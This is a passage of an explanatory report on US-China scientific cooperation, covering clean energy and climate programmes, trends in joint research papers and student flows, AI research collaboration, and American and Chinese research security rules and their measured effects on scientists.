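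GAO's *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016) is the fullest public audit of the centre's first phase. The US Energy Department had committed $47.5 million by the end of fiscal year 2015, and contributions from American participants roughly doubled that. CERC had supported about 1,100 researchers in both countries, applied for 26 patents and launched 15 products, including a sealant that cuts energy use in buildings. But the Energy Department had set no targets for any of its main performance measures, so GAO could not say whether this was a good return. Officials replied that research results are hard to predict.

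Pooling data produced some of the clearest gains. American researchers used data from a Chinese power plant to model carbon capture at an American one, and found that capture could cost much less than they had first estimated. In the vehicle programme, partners shared the results of battery tests, which saved months of work because engineers must discharge many batteries repeatedly to learn how they age.

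Companies were much less willing to share technology that they had developed before joining. American participants shared such technology with Chinese partners in only 3 of more than 80 projects, even though the Energy Department required an intellectual property plan for each research area and ran training workshops. One American company found its plan useful when a Chinese partner demanded an exclusive licence. The company wanted to license the technology to others too, and the plan supported this. But several companies told GAO that they would hesitate to share with any potential competitor, and three had doubts about Chinese courts.

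CERC's participants didn't draft their first joint US-Chinese intellectual property agreement until early 2017, about six years after work began, according to CERC-BEE's *CERC BEE Drafts Groundbreaking Joint IP Agreement* (2017). The agreement covered an open-source tool for checking the energy use of buildings. *Gains from Collaborative R&D*, a preliminary study based on interviews and CERC documents, found that many projects combined the two countries' strengths but that the centre overall was less productive than expected. It identified reconciling the two countries' intellectual property systems as one of the largest obstacles.

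According to the Congressional Research Service, some American companies and others complained that CERC had helped Chinese competitors, especially in electric vehicles. They said its focus on bringing new technology to market ignored the danger of sharing basic American know-how. GAO's figures make it unlikely that CERC explains much of China's success. Participants shared little older technology, and the two vehicle companies that discussed this with GAO said they would not share theirs in any joint research. The American contribution was also tiny compared with the $102.9 billion China invested in renewable energy in 2015 alone.

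The complaint still has some basis. Chinese engineers could learn from shared test data and from working with American colleagues, and GAO did not try to measure this. Its review also came before most of the second phase, when officials wanted projects closer to commercial use. That phase ran from 2016 to 2020, according to the World Resources Institute's *U.S.-China Clean Energy Collaboration*, and the governments did not start a third.

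### Climate cooperation from 2014

In November 2014 the two presidents jointly announced national climate goals. The United States set targets for cutting its emissions, and China said it intended to have its carbon dioxide emissions peak around 2030. The presidents repeated their support for a global deal in September 2015, and that December more than 190 countries adopted the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own non-binding target.

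American officials told GAO that trust built through CERC and a joint climate working group had helped to make the 2014 announcement possible, though they ran those programmes and had reason to think well of them. The working group's direct results were small at that stage, much smaller than the diplomatic result. The State Department had committed $5.8 million to its clean energy projects, which by late 2015 had trained 48 people out of a planned 900. The projects' emissions savings up to 2030 were forecast at 14 million tonnes, against a target of about 200,000, but the gap is so large that the target was probably badly set.

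Climate cooperation was also easier to undo, because suspending talks does a government little immediate harm. Laboratories don't lose samples, and studies don't lose patients. President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and President Biden rejoined it in 2021. China suspended climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The governments later resumed them and, in November 2023, agreed to start a new working group on climate action. Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in January 2025.

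### Conditions for success

The folic acid study had three advantages: birth defects harmed families in both countries, neither country could easily have gathered the data alone, and a cheap vitamin pill had little commercial or military value. Influenza also harmed people in both countries, and neither could easily have gathered the data on it alone. For years, neither government saw virus samples as something to withhold.

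CERC's partners shared test data more readily than technology they hoped to sell. But commercial interests do not always hinder cooperation. The US Trade and Development Agency spent $12.5 million on 24 clean energy projects in China, mostly to show that American products would work there, and GAO linked them to about $230 million in American exports. The companies were selling finished products and could keep their designs private. Joint work on AI would be harder because AI methods have both commercial and military uses.

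The dispute over H7N9 samples shows that these conditions are not enough. The virus threatened both countries in 2018 as it had in 2013, and American scientists still could not collect it themselves. China, however, had become less dependent on American help, so it had less to lose by not cooperating. Its influenza centre could sequence viruses and develop vaccine strains, partly thanks to the joint programme. This reduced dependence cannot fully explain the dispute, because the centre already had much of that ability when it shared H7N9 in 2013.

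The risk of blame also affects cooperation. Chinese officials welcomed help with routine surveillance but resisted investigations of bird flu, SARS and COVID-19 that might have shown where an outbreak began or who had concealed it. The Wuhan notebooks concerned a shared danger and contained data that Americans could not get elsewhere, but after the outbreak they were also possible evidence against the institute. Cooperation is more likely to last if partners agree on access before anything goes wrong, although the Wuhan institute's refusal shows that an agreement alone may not be enough.

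Climate change raises a different problem, because even if scientists establish that a harm is shared, governments cooperate only while both accept that it is worth acting on. These cases are few, and it is easy to find a pattern in them afterwards, so they are better evidence of what can stop joint work than of what guarantees it.

### Health and climate ties in 2026

Official climate cooperation has largely stopped. In June 2026 a Chinese minister said that global climate work had to continue without the United States, according to Euronews' *Climate cooperation must go on despite US absence, Chinese minister says* (2026). That November, the UN climate conference in Turkey ended without an overall agreement. The European Union, Pacific island states and others rejected a text that did not mention fossil fuels, and many poorer countries objected to the lack of firm financial commitments.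 China's delegation expressed deep disappointment, according to Global Times' *Chinese environmental official expresses 'deep disappointment' as COP31 ends without major deal* (2026).

That month, Xi, Trump and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, agreed to increase production of oil products, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026). Eco-Business' *Democratic midterm wins may boost COP31 hopes* explains that the Democrats' gains in the American midterm elections are unlikely to change much soon, because Trump still controls climate policy.

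In health, the United States has also left the WHO, which had often acted as a go-between. Trump gave the required year's notice in January 2025. China says it wants closer ties. At a Beijing hospital's anniversary in September 2026, Vice-Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for more cooperation on infectious disease and cancer and more exchanges of doctors and students, according to China Daily's *China, US call for deeper health cooperation* (2026). At the event, the hospital signed a five-year cooperation memorandum with the China Medical Board, a private American foundation that helped found the hospital in 1921.

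## Joint research and the movement of scientists

Most scientific cooperation between the United States and China happens without either government arranging it. The two governments issue visas and pay for much of the research, but they rarely choose the partners.

### How scientists find their partners

In 1978, the year before the STA, scientists in the two countries published 3 papers together. *Recent Developments in China-U.S. Cooperation in Science* (Wagner, Bornmann and Leydesdorff, 2014) reports 2,594 joint papers in 2000 and 20,371 in 2012. China's share of American international papers tripled to about 16% in the decade to 2012. Russia's share fell from 3.9% in 1997 to 2.4% in 2012, even though the US government spent more than $300 million a year during the 1990s on finding civilian uses for Russian science and building ties with it, and had no such fund for China.

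Wagner and colleagues conclude that scientists' own interests drove the growth. Their conclusion fits the American side better than the Chinese side, because the Chinese government spent heavily on sending its scientists to the United States.

Many of these partnerships begin when a Chinese student joins an American laboratory for a doctorate. The student publishes with the head of the laboratory for several years, then keeps working with the same people after taking a job in either country. Visiting posts create similar ties in less time, and some researchers hold positions in both countries at once.

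*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2024) compared AI scientists who had moved between the two countries with others of similar experience, output and citations. Scientists in China who had come from the United States wrote 54% of their later papers with someone in the United States, compared with 3% for those who had not. Scientists in the United States who had come from China wrote 42% of theirs with someone in China, compared with 1.5% for the rest.

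Scientists who move between the two countries also keep working with colleagues in the country they left. Ten years after moving to China, scientists still had an American-based co-author on about 36% of their papers. Among those who moved to the United States, the rate of joint work with China rose slightly over the decade after the move. Software that guesses ancestry from names classed at least 96% of the movers in each direction as Asian, so few were Americans without family ties to Asia.

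Researchers also learn from each other without working together, because AI scientists publish much of their work openly and present it at the same conferences. Chinese researchers presented more papers than Americans at NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's most prestigious conferences, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). In March 2026 the organisers published a handbook linking to a broad US sanctions database that includes dozens of Chinese entities, and for a time it looked as if many Chinese researchers would have to stay away from the conference.

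### Counting joint papers

Studies differ on whether US-China research is growing or shrinking, partly because they count it differently. A whole count gives each country full credit for any paper with at least one author there. A fractional count divides the credit among the authors, so a paper by one American and one Chinese scientist counts for more than a paper with three German authors as well. Other studies report joint papers as a share of one country's output or, as Kitajima and Okamura did, of the two countries' combined output.

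Suppose American institutions publish 400 papers in one year and Chinese institutions publish 200, and 40 of these are joint. Each joint paper has one American and one Chinese author. Five years later, the United States still publishes 400 papers, but China publishes 500, and 50 are joint. Of these joint papers, 20 still have two authors, and the other 30 also have three German authors.

A simple fractional count multiplies the American share of a paper's authors by the Chinese share. A paper with one American and one Chinese author scores ½ × ½ = 0.25 if they are its only authors, and ⅕ × ⅕ = 0.04 if it has five authors in total.

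| Measure | First year | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Whole count | 40 | 50 |
| Fractional count | 40 × 0.25 = 10 | (20 × 0.25) + (30 × 0.04) = 6.2 |
| Share of American papers | 40 ÷ 400 = 10% | 50 ÷ 400 = 12.5% |
| Share of Chinese papers | 40 ÷ 200 = 20% | 50 ÷ 500 = 10% |
| Share of the two countries' combined papers | 40 ÷ 560 = 7.1% | 50 ÷ 850 = 5.9% |

All of these figures are correct, so an American official could say that China has become a more important partner, while a Chinese official could say that the United States has become half as important to China. The whole count best indicates how many projects exist, but it overstates cooperation when author lists grow. Shares show how much a country relies on a partner, but they fall whenever the country's other research grows faster than its work with that partner.

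China's joint papers with the United States rose from 55,279 in 2017–2019 to 56,159 in 2019–2021, but their share of all China's international papers fell from 44.5% to 39.2%, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Recent Trends in China's Collaborative Research with Developed Countries* (2026).

### The rise and decline of joint papers

Chinese scientists led a larger share of joint research as it grew. The first author of a paper has usually done most of the work. In 2000, American and Chinese scientists were first authors on joint papers about equally often, but by 2012 Chinese scientists were first authors on 11,319 and Americans on 7,391.

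Joint US-China research continued to grow for several more years, from 167,434 papers in 2013–2017 to 263,615 in 2018–2022, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency. The later total was more than three times China's total with Britain, its second-largest partner. But the number of papers China published with Britain more than doubled between the two periods, while the number with the United States grew by about 60%.

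By most measures, the turning point in US-China joint research came in 2019. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (Wagner and Cai, 2022) found that, by whole counts, US-China papers fell from 2.71% of the world's papers in 2019 to 2.36% in 2021. Papers with American co-authors fell from 12% of China's output in 2016 to 8% in 2021.

More recent figures show a further decline. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian security think tank ASPI, uses fractional counts of papers on 74 critical technologies up to 2024. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and in just over a quarter by the time of the study. ASPI also calculates "collaboration intensity", which divides the fractional count of joint papers by the geometric average of the two countries' research output. By this measure, collaboration is falling back towards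 its 2005 level. The decline across all of science is probably smaller, because critical technologies are the fields where governments worry most about leaks.

Part of the fall in shares reflects the growth of Chinese science. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that the international share of China's papers fell in all 20 fields it examined between 2018 and 2022. The drop was 2.7 percentage points in engineering but 17.3 in psychology, which has few military uses. If security rules were the main cause, one would expect a larger drop in engineering. The study argues that Chinese scientists now have more good partners at home. According to Scientific American, China's annual output almost doubled between 2018 and 2023, to 759,000 articles, so even a much smaller international share meant more international papers than before.

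But growth in China's domestic research cannot explain why the United States lost ground to Europe. It should also have reduced the share of China's papers with European co-authors, but Wagner and Cai found that this share held steady. Clarivate, which runs a large database of scientific papers, reported in December 2025 that China might soon do more joint work with the European Union than with the United States. Something particular to US-China relations must therefore account for part of the decline. Political tension and research security rules are the obvious candidates.

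The decline is also uneven across fields. From 2018 to 2021, joint papers declined most in materials science, microbiology and physics. Computer science remained one of the fields with the most US-China work, although its share fell in 2021. Joint work grew in space science, even though US law has restricted NASA's dealings with China since 2011. Whole counting may help explain this growth. Astronomy papers can have hundreds of authors, and a paper counts as US-China work if it has at least one American and one Chinese author, even if the two had no direct contact.

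### Joint research on AI

AlShebli and colleagues studied about 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory, and counted it as a US-China collaboration if it had a co-author in the other country. They measured impact by the number of citations a paper received in its first two years. They compared each joint paper with papers from the same year and institution that had the same number of authors but no co-author in the other country.

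Throughout the period, Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations than similar papers without them. For American-led papers, a Chinese co-author made no difference during the first decade but brought a significant advantage in the last five years. The result held for citations counted over five years instead of two, and the advantage was larger in AI than in seven other fields of computer science. Joint papers were also more likely to appear at the top five AI conferences.

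This does not prove that working together made the research better. Strong researchers attract foreign partners more easily, so their papers might have done just as well without those partners. The study also compared papers with the same last author, and joint papers still did better, so the tendency of better laboratory heads to collaborate more cannot fully explain the advantage. But the comparison cannot detect whether laboratory heads save their best ideas for foreign partnerships or whether the foreign co-authors are unusually able.

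A joint paper also has two groups of colleagues likely to cite it. The researchers tested for national favouritism by excluding citations from the lead author's own country, but for an American-led paper, this still counts all citations from China, where the co-author's colleagues work. The conference result is better evidence on this point because reviewers there do not see the authors' names.

The United States and China may not gain equally from joint AI research. AlShebli and colleagues found that American papers had the most impact with Chinese co-authors, whereas Chinese papers had more impact with co-authors from India, South Korea, Australia, Britain or Canada than with Americans. They suggest that the United States may have more to lose from a separation, but call for further research. Their data end before the boom in large language models and include few papers in Chinese.

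More recent counts suggest that joint AI research is no longer growing quickly but has not collapsed. Researchers in the two countries wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in about a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *Chart of the week* (2025). *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites Stanford University's finding that the number of joint papers per year roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021. It also links a fall in the international share of machine learning papers from 2020 to 2024 to less US-China collaboration. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who analysed 1.4 million AI publications, conclude that collaboration peaked in 2017–2021 and call the period since then one of "strategic bifurcation".

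The latest figures come from WIRED magazine, which used an AI coding tool to analyse the 5,290 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. It found that 141 involved collaboration between American and Chinese laboratories, compared with 134 of 4,497 a year earlier, according to Ben's Bites' *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*. The number rose, but the share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, and both changes are too small to establish a trend. WIRED also found that 106 Chinese papers featured Llama, an American model that anyone can download, so American work reaches Chinese laboratories even without a joint project.

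### Students in both directions

If doctoral training leads to joint papers, student numbers are an early sign of future cooperation. The number of Chinese students in the United States peaked at 372,532 in 2019–20 and fell to 265,919 in 2024–25 (Chen, *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?*, 2026). It fell again in 2025–26, to 254,458, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (*中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人*, 2026). That was the sixth annual fall in a row and left the total 32% below its peak.

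Research has lost fewer people than this total suggests. Undergraduates account for most of the fall, from about 148,000 in 2019–20 to 75,000 in 2025–26. The number of graduate students, who do much of the work in American laboratories, fell from about 137,000 to 114,000 over the same period, according to another Huxiu article, *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026). Chinese students have also moved away from business degrees, and 23% now study mathematics or computer science. The official total also includes about 66,000 others, most of whom are probably recent graduates on a work-training scheme.

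The total also changes slowly because students stay for several years, so new visas give an earlier indication. From May to August 2025, the United States issued 40,034 student visas to Chinese citizens, 34% fewer than in the same months of 2024, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin in *特朗普再上台后中国留学生获签数量大减 美全球学签拒签率达十年最高* (2026). An early survey of about 800 American universities in autumn 2026 found 15% fewer foreign graduate students overall, so the number from China may soon fall faster.

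The share of Chinese students abroad who were in the United States fell from about 48% in 2012 to about 28% in 2021, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency. Britain, Australia, Japan and Canada each had at least 100,000 Chinese students.

Fewer than 2,000 Americans now study in China, down from about 11,000 in 2019, and they are mostly undergraduates on short programmes. The United States hosts more than a hundred Chinese students for each of them. Scientific ties therefore depend heavily on Chinese people being willing to move to the United States and on the United States being willing to admit them. The imbalance also leaves American universities with few researchers who know Chinese laboratories first-hand.

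### Where leading Chinese-born AI researchers work

Some American officials fear that the United States is training researchers who will go home and build AI for its main rival. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tested this for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. They started from an earlier study of 675 authors with papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2019. Of these, 100 had earned their first degrees in China and were working or studying at American institutions. The study treats a first degree from a Chinese university as a sign that someone came from China.

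Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were in other countries. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. The share who stayed is close to the long-term rate of about 90% for Chinese students who earned American doctorates.

The few who left were influential. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among China's best. Counting the people who stayed or left does not measure the effect of a single departure like his.

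The sample is small and consists of people who were already successful in the United States before the worst of the tensions, so it cannot show what younger researchers are choosing. The evidence on younger researchers is less favourable to the United States. Chinese institutions employed 11% of the authors in the 2019 study and 28% of those in a repeat study of NeurIPS 2022, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%. The second study also reported that more Chinese researchers were staying in China, but gave no figure.

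Even so, American AI laboratories may depend on Chinese talent more than they did before. In the 2019 sample, 27% of researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives a later figure of 38% from the same research group, the Paulson Institute. China now trains so many leading researchers that the Chinese share of staff at American institutions can grow even while those institutions attract a smaller fraction of the people China trains.

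### Company laboratories in China

Researchers could also join the international AI community without leaving China. Bill Gates set up the laboratory now called Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing in 1998, with Kai-Fu Lee, who later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, as its first head, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). The laboratory hired recent doctoral graduates and took interns from Chinese universities. They worked alongside experienced researchers and published at the same conferences as their American colleagues. Microsoft could recruit people who might never have moved to its headquarters near Seattle, and the laboratory trained researchers in China when Chinese companies did little advanced research.

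Both countries benefited from the laboratory's best-known work. In 2015 four of its researchers introduced residual networks, a design that made it practical to train neural networks with far more layers than before. AI developers around the world still use the idea. One of the four, Kaiming He, moved to Facebook's AI laboratory in California and later to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Another, Jian Sun, became chief scientist of Megvii, a Chinese company known for facial recognition.

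Chinese companies have since taken over part of this role. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted papers that companies and universities wrote together for leading AI conferences. Microsoft Research Asia had the most in 2017, but the Chinese technology company Alibaba led by 2019. Students in China who want to do advanced AI research in a company no longer need to work for an American one.

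## Research security rules and their measured effects

Scientists mostly choose their own foreign partners, but governments can make a partnership illegal, expensive or frightening. American research security rules work mainly through grants, visas and prosecutions. China relies more on controlling data and who may travel.

### The Wolf Amendment

In April 2011 Congress added a condition on space research to a spending law at the urging of Representative Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican. It bars NASA and OSTP from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies, and from hosting official Chinese visitors at NASA sites. Congress has repeated the condition in later spending laws. It applies only to the two agencies and the researchers they fund. NASA may still join a project that includes China if other countries also take part.

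OSTP's inclusion is awkward because it is also responsible for the STA. OSTP's director met Chinese officials in Washington weeks after the amendment passed, and GAO concluded that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. The Justice Department disagreed, arguing that Congress could not use a spending condition to restrict the president's diplomacy.

NASA can make an exception to the Wolf Amendment if it certifies to Congress in advance that an activity will not pass on sensitive technology or involve officials with a direct role in human rights abuses. It did so in late 2023 so that NASA-funded researchers could apply to study Moon rocks that a Chinese probe had brought back. But officials have sometimes read the law too broadly. In 2013 NASA turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on planets outside the solar system, then reversed itself after Representative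 Frank Wolf, the law's author, pointed out that it covered only bilateral meetings.

Nobody has isolated the amendment's effect on research. The growth in joint space science papers is weak evidence that it did little harm, because the data from Wagner and Cai begin five years after the amendment and many astronomers do not depend on NASA.

### The China Initiative and grant disclosure

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, and named universities among the targets. Prosecutors used existing laws on trade secrets, fraud and false statements, and usually charged academics with hiding a Chinese post or Chinese money from an American funding agency. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that prosecutors openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged two dozen.

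The best-known defendant was Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). After federal agents arrested him in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. A year later prosecutors dropped every charge. The Justice Department stopped using the name China Initiative in February 2022, though Xie and colleagues argue that the work continued. That month Thorp (2022), the editor of the *Science* journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* that the campaign had found very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China.

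A separate NIH campaign reached more academics than the prosecutors charged. In August 2018 the NIH director wrote to American universities asking them to look for undisclosed foreign funding. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists at 93 or more institutions, and that 90% concerned China. Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs, but few faced a criminal investigation, so courts tested little of the evidence. According to *Pandora's Box*, a later NIH director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers.

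Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, federal agencies may no longer fund researchers who take part in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", even if they disclose it. The term covers programmes that offer money, titles or posts in return for acts such as handing over unpublished data, recruiting others or hiding the arrangement from an American employer.

### Visa limits and revocations

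In 2018 the State Department began limiting some Chinese graduate students in robotics, aviation and advanced manufacturing to one-year visas. In May 2020 President Trump barred graduate students and researchers with ties to any Chinese body that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian economy and its military. Undergraduates are exempt. By September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under this order. President Biden kept it in force. The government has never published the list of institutions it uses, so applicants can't know beforehand whether their university disqualifies them.

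In May 2025 Secretary of State Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields, but within months Trump was talking about admitting 600,000 Chinese students.

The effect of these limits is hard to separate from that of the pandemic. Student visas for Chinese citizens fell in 2020 to about a tenth of their earlier level, according to Wagner and Cai, but American consulates in China were closed for much of that year.

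### The Pentagon's list

Section 1286 of the 2019 defence law requires the Pentagon to list foreign institutions whose activities could divert American-funded research to governments such as China's. The list at first consisted mostly of military academies and universities close to China's arms industry, according to the research firm Kharon. In June 2025 the Pentagon added civilian institutions, including Chongqing University and Dalian University of Technology (UC Irvine, *Institutions added to the 1286 list*, 2025).

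The update of July 23, 2026 brought the total to 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, 88 of them Chinese. It added Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two of China's most prestigious. According to a University of Illinois notice, it also added the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The 2025 update had named only some of the academy's institutes. Listing the whole academy would affect far more scientists than listing any university.

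The list was only a warning for years, until Congress turned it into a funding ban in the defence law for fiscal year 2025. The law stops the Pentagon from paying universities for research done with a listed institution, according to the Association of American Universities' summary, *FY25 NDAA Research Security Provisions* (2024). The next year's law extended the ban by one year. Negotiators dropped two harsher proposals from that law, the American Institute of Physics reported, including one that would have stopped universities with Pentagon research money from signing any contract with China or certain other countries.

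In a January 2026 memorandum, the Pentagon went further than Congress required by extending the ban to institutions and companies on a dozen other government lists, and to research that uses their equipment. A decision matrix from the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026), explains how officials should apply the rules to "fundamental research", meaning work that scientists ordinarily publish. The rules cover a project's lead scientists and others essential to it.

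A hypothetical American materials scientist wrote a paper with a colleague at Shanghai Jiao Tong in 2024 and now wants a Pentagon grant. Officials look back five years and use the lists in force on the day of the review, so the paper counts even though the university was not yet listed. They cannot refuse the grant because of the paper alone, but they will require steps to reduce the risk, which they choose case by case. If the new project includes the same colleague, the Pentagon can't fund it unless a senior official grants a waiver on national security grounds. The ban does not cover grants from other agencies, but the Pentagon has warned universities that working with a listed institution could "negatively impact their eligibility" for federal funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*.

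The Pentagon also ordered 30 American universities to audit their ties to listed institutions and to successors of Confucius Institutes, the Chinese-funded language centres. The universities had to report by August 31, 2026, and risked losing federal funding (Peck, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). In October the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party announced in a press release, *Moolenaar* (2026), that the audits had ended more than 80 collaborations. Another account refers to more than 80 "termination-related actions", which may be a looser category. Neither figure shows how many of these ties involved sensitive research.

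The changes of 2026 have come mainly from the Pentagon, because the next defence bill was still unfinished in mid-October. By then it had passed the House and a Senate committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The ban in the current law applies to money for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, but the Pentagon's own rules have no end date. Universities would probably still face the restrictions, then, if Congress let its ban lapse. The State Department has also begun to target universities that accept money from foreign entities on government watch lists, according to CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities*.

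China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese institutions, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). The Pentagon's list shuts Fudan University out of Pentagon-funded work. Eight days before Fudan was listed, two researchers there published a paper calling for narrower cooperation within clearly defined boundaries, as Chen reported in the South China Morning Post.

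### China's limits on data, archives and travel

China's Data Security Law of 2021 and the regulations under it require institutions to pass a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad. In March 2024 the internet regulator exempted data from academic cooperation that contains neither important data nor personal information. The exemption helps physics more than medicine, because medical data usually concern people. Foreign organisations also may not collect human genetic material in China themselves; they need a Chinese partner and government approval. The United States imposed a similar limit in April 2025, when NIH closed its restricted databases of human data to institutions in China and five other countries.

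Historians and social scientists have lost sources too. China's Foreign Ministry opened its archive to scholars in 2004 and withdrew most of the files about a decade later. In April 2023 the country's main academic database, CNKI, cut many foreign universities off from Chinese dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Three months later a revised counter-espionage law widened the definition of spying to cover any documents or data related to national security and interests. A foreign researcher who collects local statistics can't easily tell which data the law covers, and could be imprisoned for a mistake.

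China also restricts the movement of people who work on AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that they might reveal secrets or that American officials might detain them as bargaining chips. The Information, a technology news site, reported that some staff at the AI company DeepSeek had given up their passports. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, and no published rule sets out who needs permission. A Chinese engineer who has given up a passport has no remedy comparable to Gang Chen's ability to fight criminal charges in open court.

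China is tightening control over its research. A report for the US National Science Foundation, summarised by the Hoover Institution, cites Chinese policy documents that give a single Communist Party commission authority over both civilian and military research. It also finds that more and more information about Chinese research is disappearing from public view. American researchers therefore know less about their Chinese partners at a time when US rules require them to check those partners more carefully.

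### The security case

Chinese agents and individual researchers have stolen American technology, sometimes through academic channels. Xu Yanjun, an officer in China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk at a Chinese aeronautics university in 2017, then pressed for details of the company's engine fan blades. An American court sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison in 2022. Li Chen and Yu Zhou, a married couple who worked in research laboratories at a children's hospital in Ohio, admitted conspiring to steal the hospital's methods for isolating particles that cells release. They had started a company in China to sell kits based on the research. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI computing systems while working to build a start-up in China.

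These cases involved secrets that theft laws already protected. The Pentagon's list restricts research that scientists intend to publish, which requires further justification. Officials argue that joint projects pass on skills, equipment and unpublished results as well as papers, and that a Chinese university cannot keep these from the army if the state wants them.

There is evidence that some Chinese research partners of American institutions have military links. Kharon reports that a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong worked on hypersonic weapons, including parts for missiles meant to sink aircraft carriers, while it had ties to American universities and companies. In September 2025 a House investigation found about 1,400 papers published over two years with both Pentagon funding and Chinese partners. More than 700 of them involved organisations linked to China's defence research and industry.

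But a military link shows only that a leak was possible. Neither the House count nor Kharon's account shows that a particular joint project taught Chinese weapons designers anything they could not have read in the published paper. This would be hard to prove because the Chinese army doesn't disclose where its ideas come from, so the case for the list rests on caution. That case is strongest for laboratories that do weapons work and weaker for whole universities, where a ban also covers historians of medicine and crop disease researchers.

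Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state who now directs the Hoover Institution, takes the danger seriously but has said that American universities should keep admitting Chinese students.

### Fear among Chinese-origin scientists

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, and most of these feared legal trouble over mistakes on forms. Yet 89% of all respondents wanted to help the United States keep its lead in science.

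These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-origin scientists as a whole. Xie and colleagues could not draw a random sample, so they recruited respondents through professional associations and the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that formed in response to Gang Chen's arrest. They warn that frightened scientists were more likely to answer, and that some may have overstated the harm. The China Initiative was only one source of fear. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67% of respondents chose government investigations and 65% chose anti-Asian hate and violence, which had risen during the pandemic. Two earlier surveys gave similar results, but they may have had similar biases.

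Far fewer scientists left than considered leaving. Xie and colleagues also used publication records to count scientists with Chinese surnames who began their careers in the United States and later replaced their American affiliation with a Chinese one. Their counts total 715 departures in 2015, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. The increase was larger in number but smaller in percentage terms in the three years after the China Initiative began in 2018 (40%) than in the three years before (49%), so their conclusion that the trend "picked up speed" after 2018 holds only for the number of people. The long-term attraction of better-funded Chinese universities explains these counts at least as well as a sudden reaction to American prosecutions.

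### Comparing scientists with and without ties to China

A stronger method compares changes over time in two groups of scientists. If citations fall 15% after 2018 for scientists with ties to China and 5% for similar colleagues without such ties, the estimated effect is a drop of 10 percentage points. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general budget cut, does not change the estimate.

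Jia and colleagues compared 35,140 American laboratory heads in the life sciences who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 who had worked only with partners in other foreign countries. After 2018, the scientists with ties to China published 2.1% fewer biomedical papers than expected from the other group's record, and those papers received 10.1% fewer citations. The losses were no larger at universities with publicly known NIH investigations than elsewhere, which suggests that fear spread well beyond the people under suspicion.

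COVID-19 is the main alternative explanation, because China's long border closure hurt scientists with Chinese partners more than others. Jia and colleagues note that the decline began in 2019 and that excluding papers on COVID-19 changes the results little. They also found larger losses in fields that depend more on NIH money, which suggests that NIH's investigations contributed. Losses were also larger in fields with more US-China work, but closed borders would have produced the same pattern. The pandemic may therefore explain part of the later loss, but not the start of the decline. The study does not show whether the papers got worse or other scientists became reluctant to cite them.

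Interviews with 12 scientists help explain the losses. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them had almost closed their laboratory. Others had kept their grants but stopped starting projects with China, because any mistake in their paperwork might lead to an investigation. They lost access to Chinese equipment and to a source of good graduate students.

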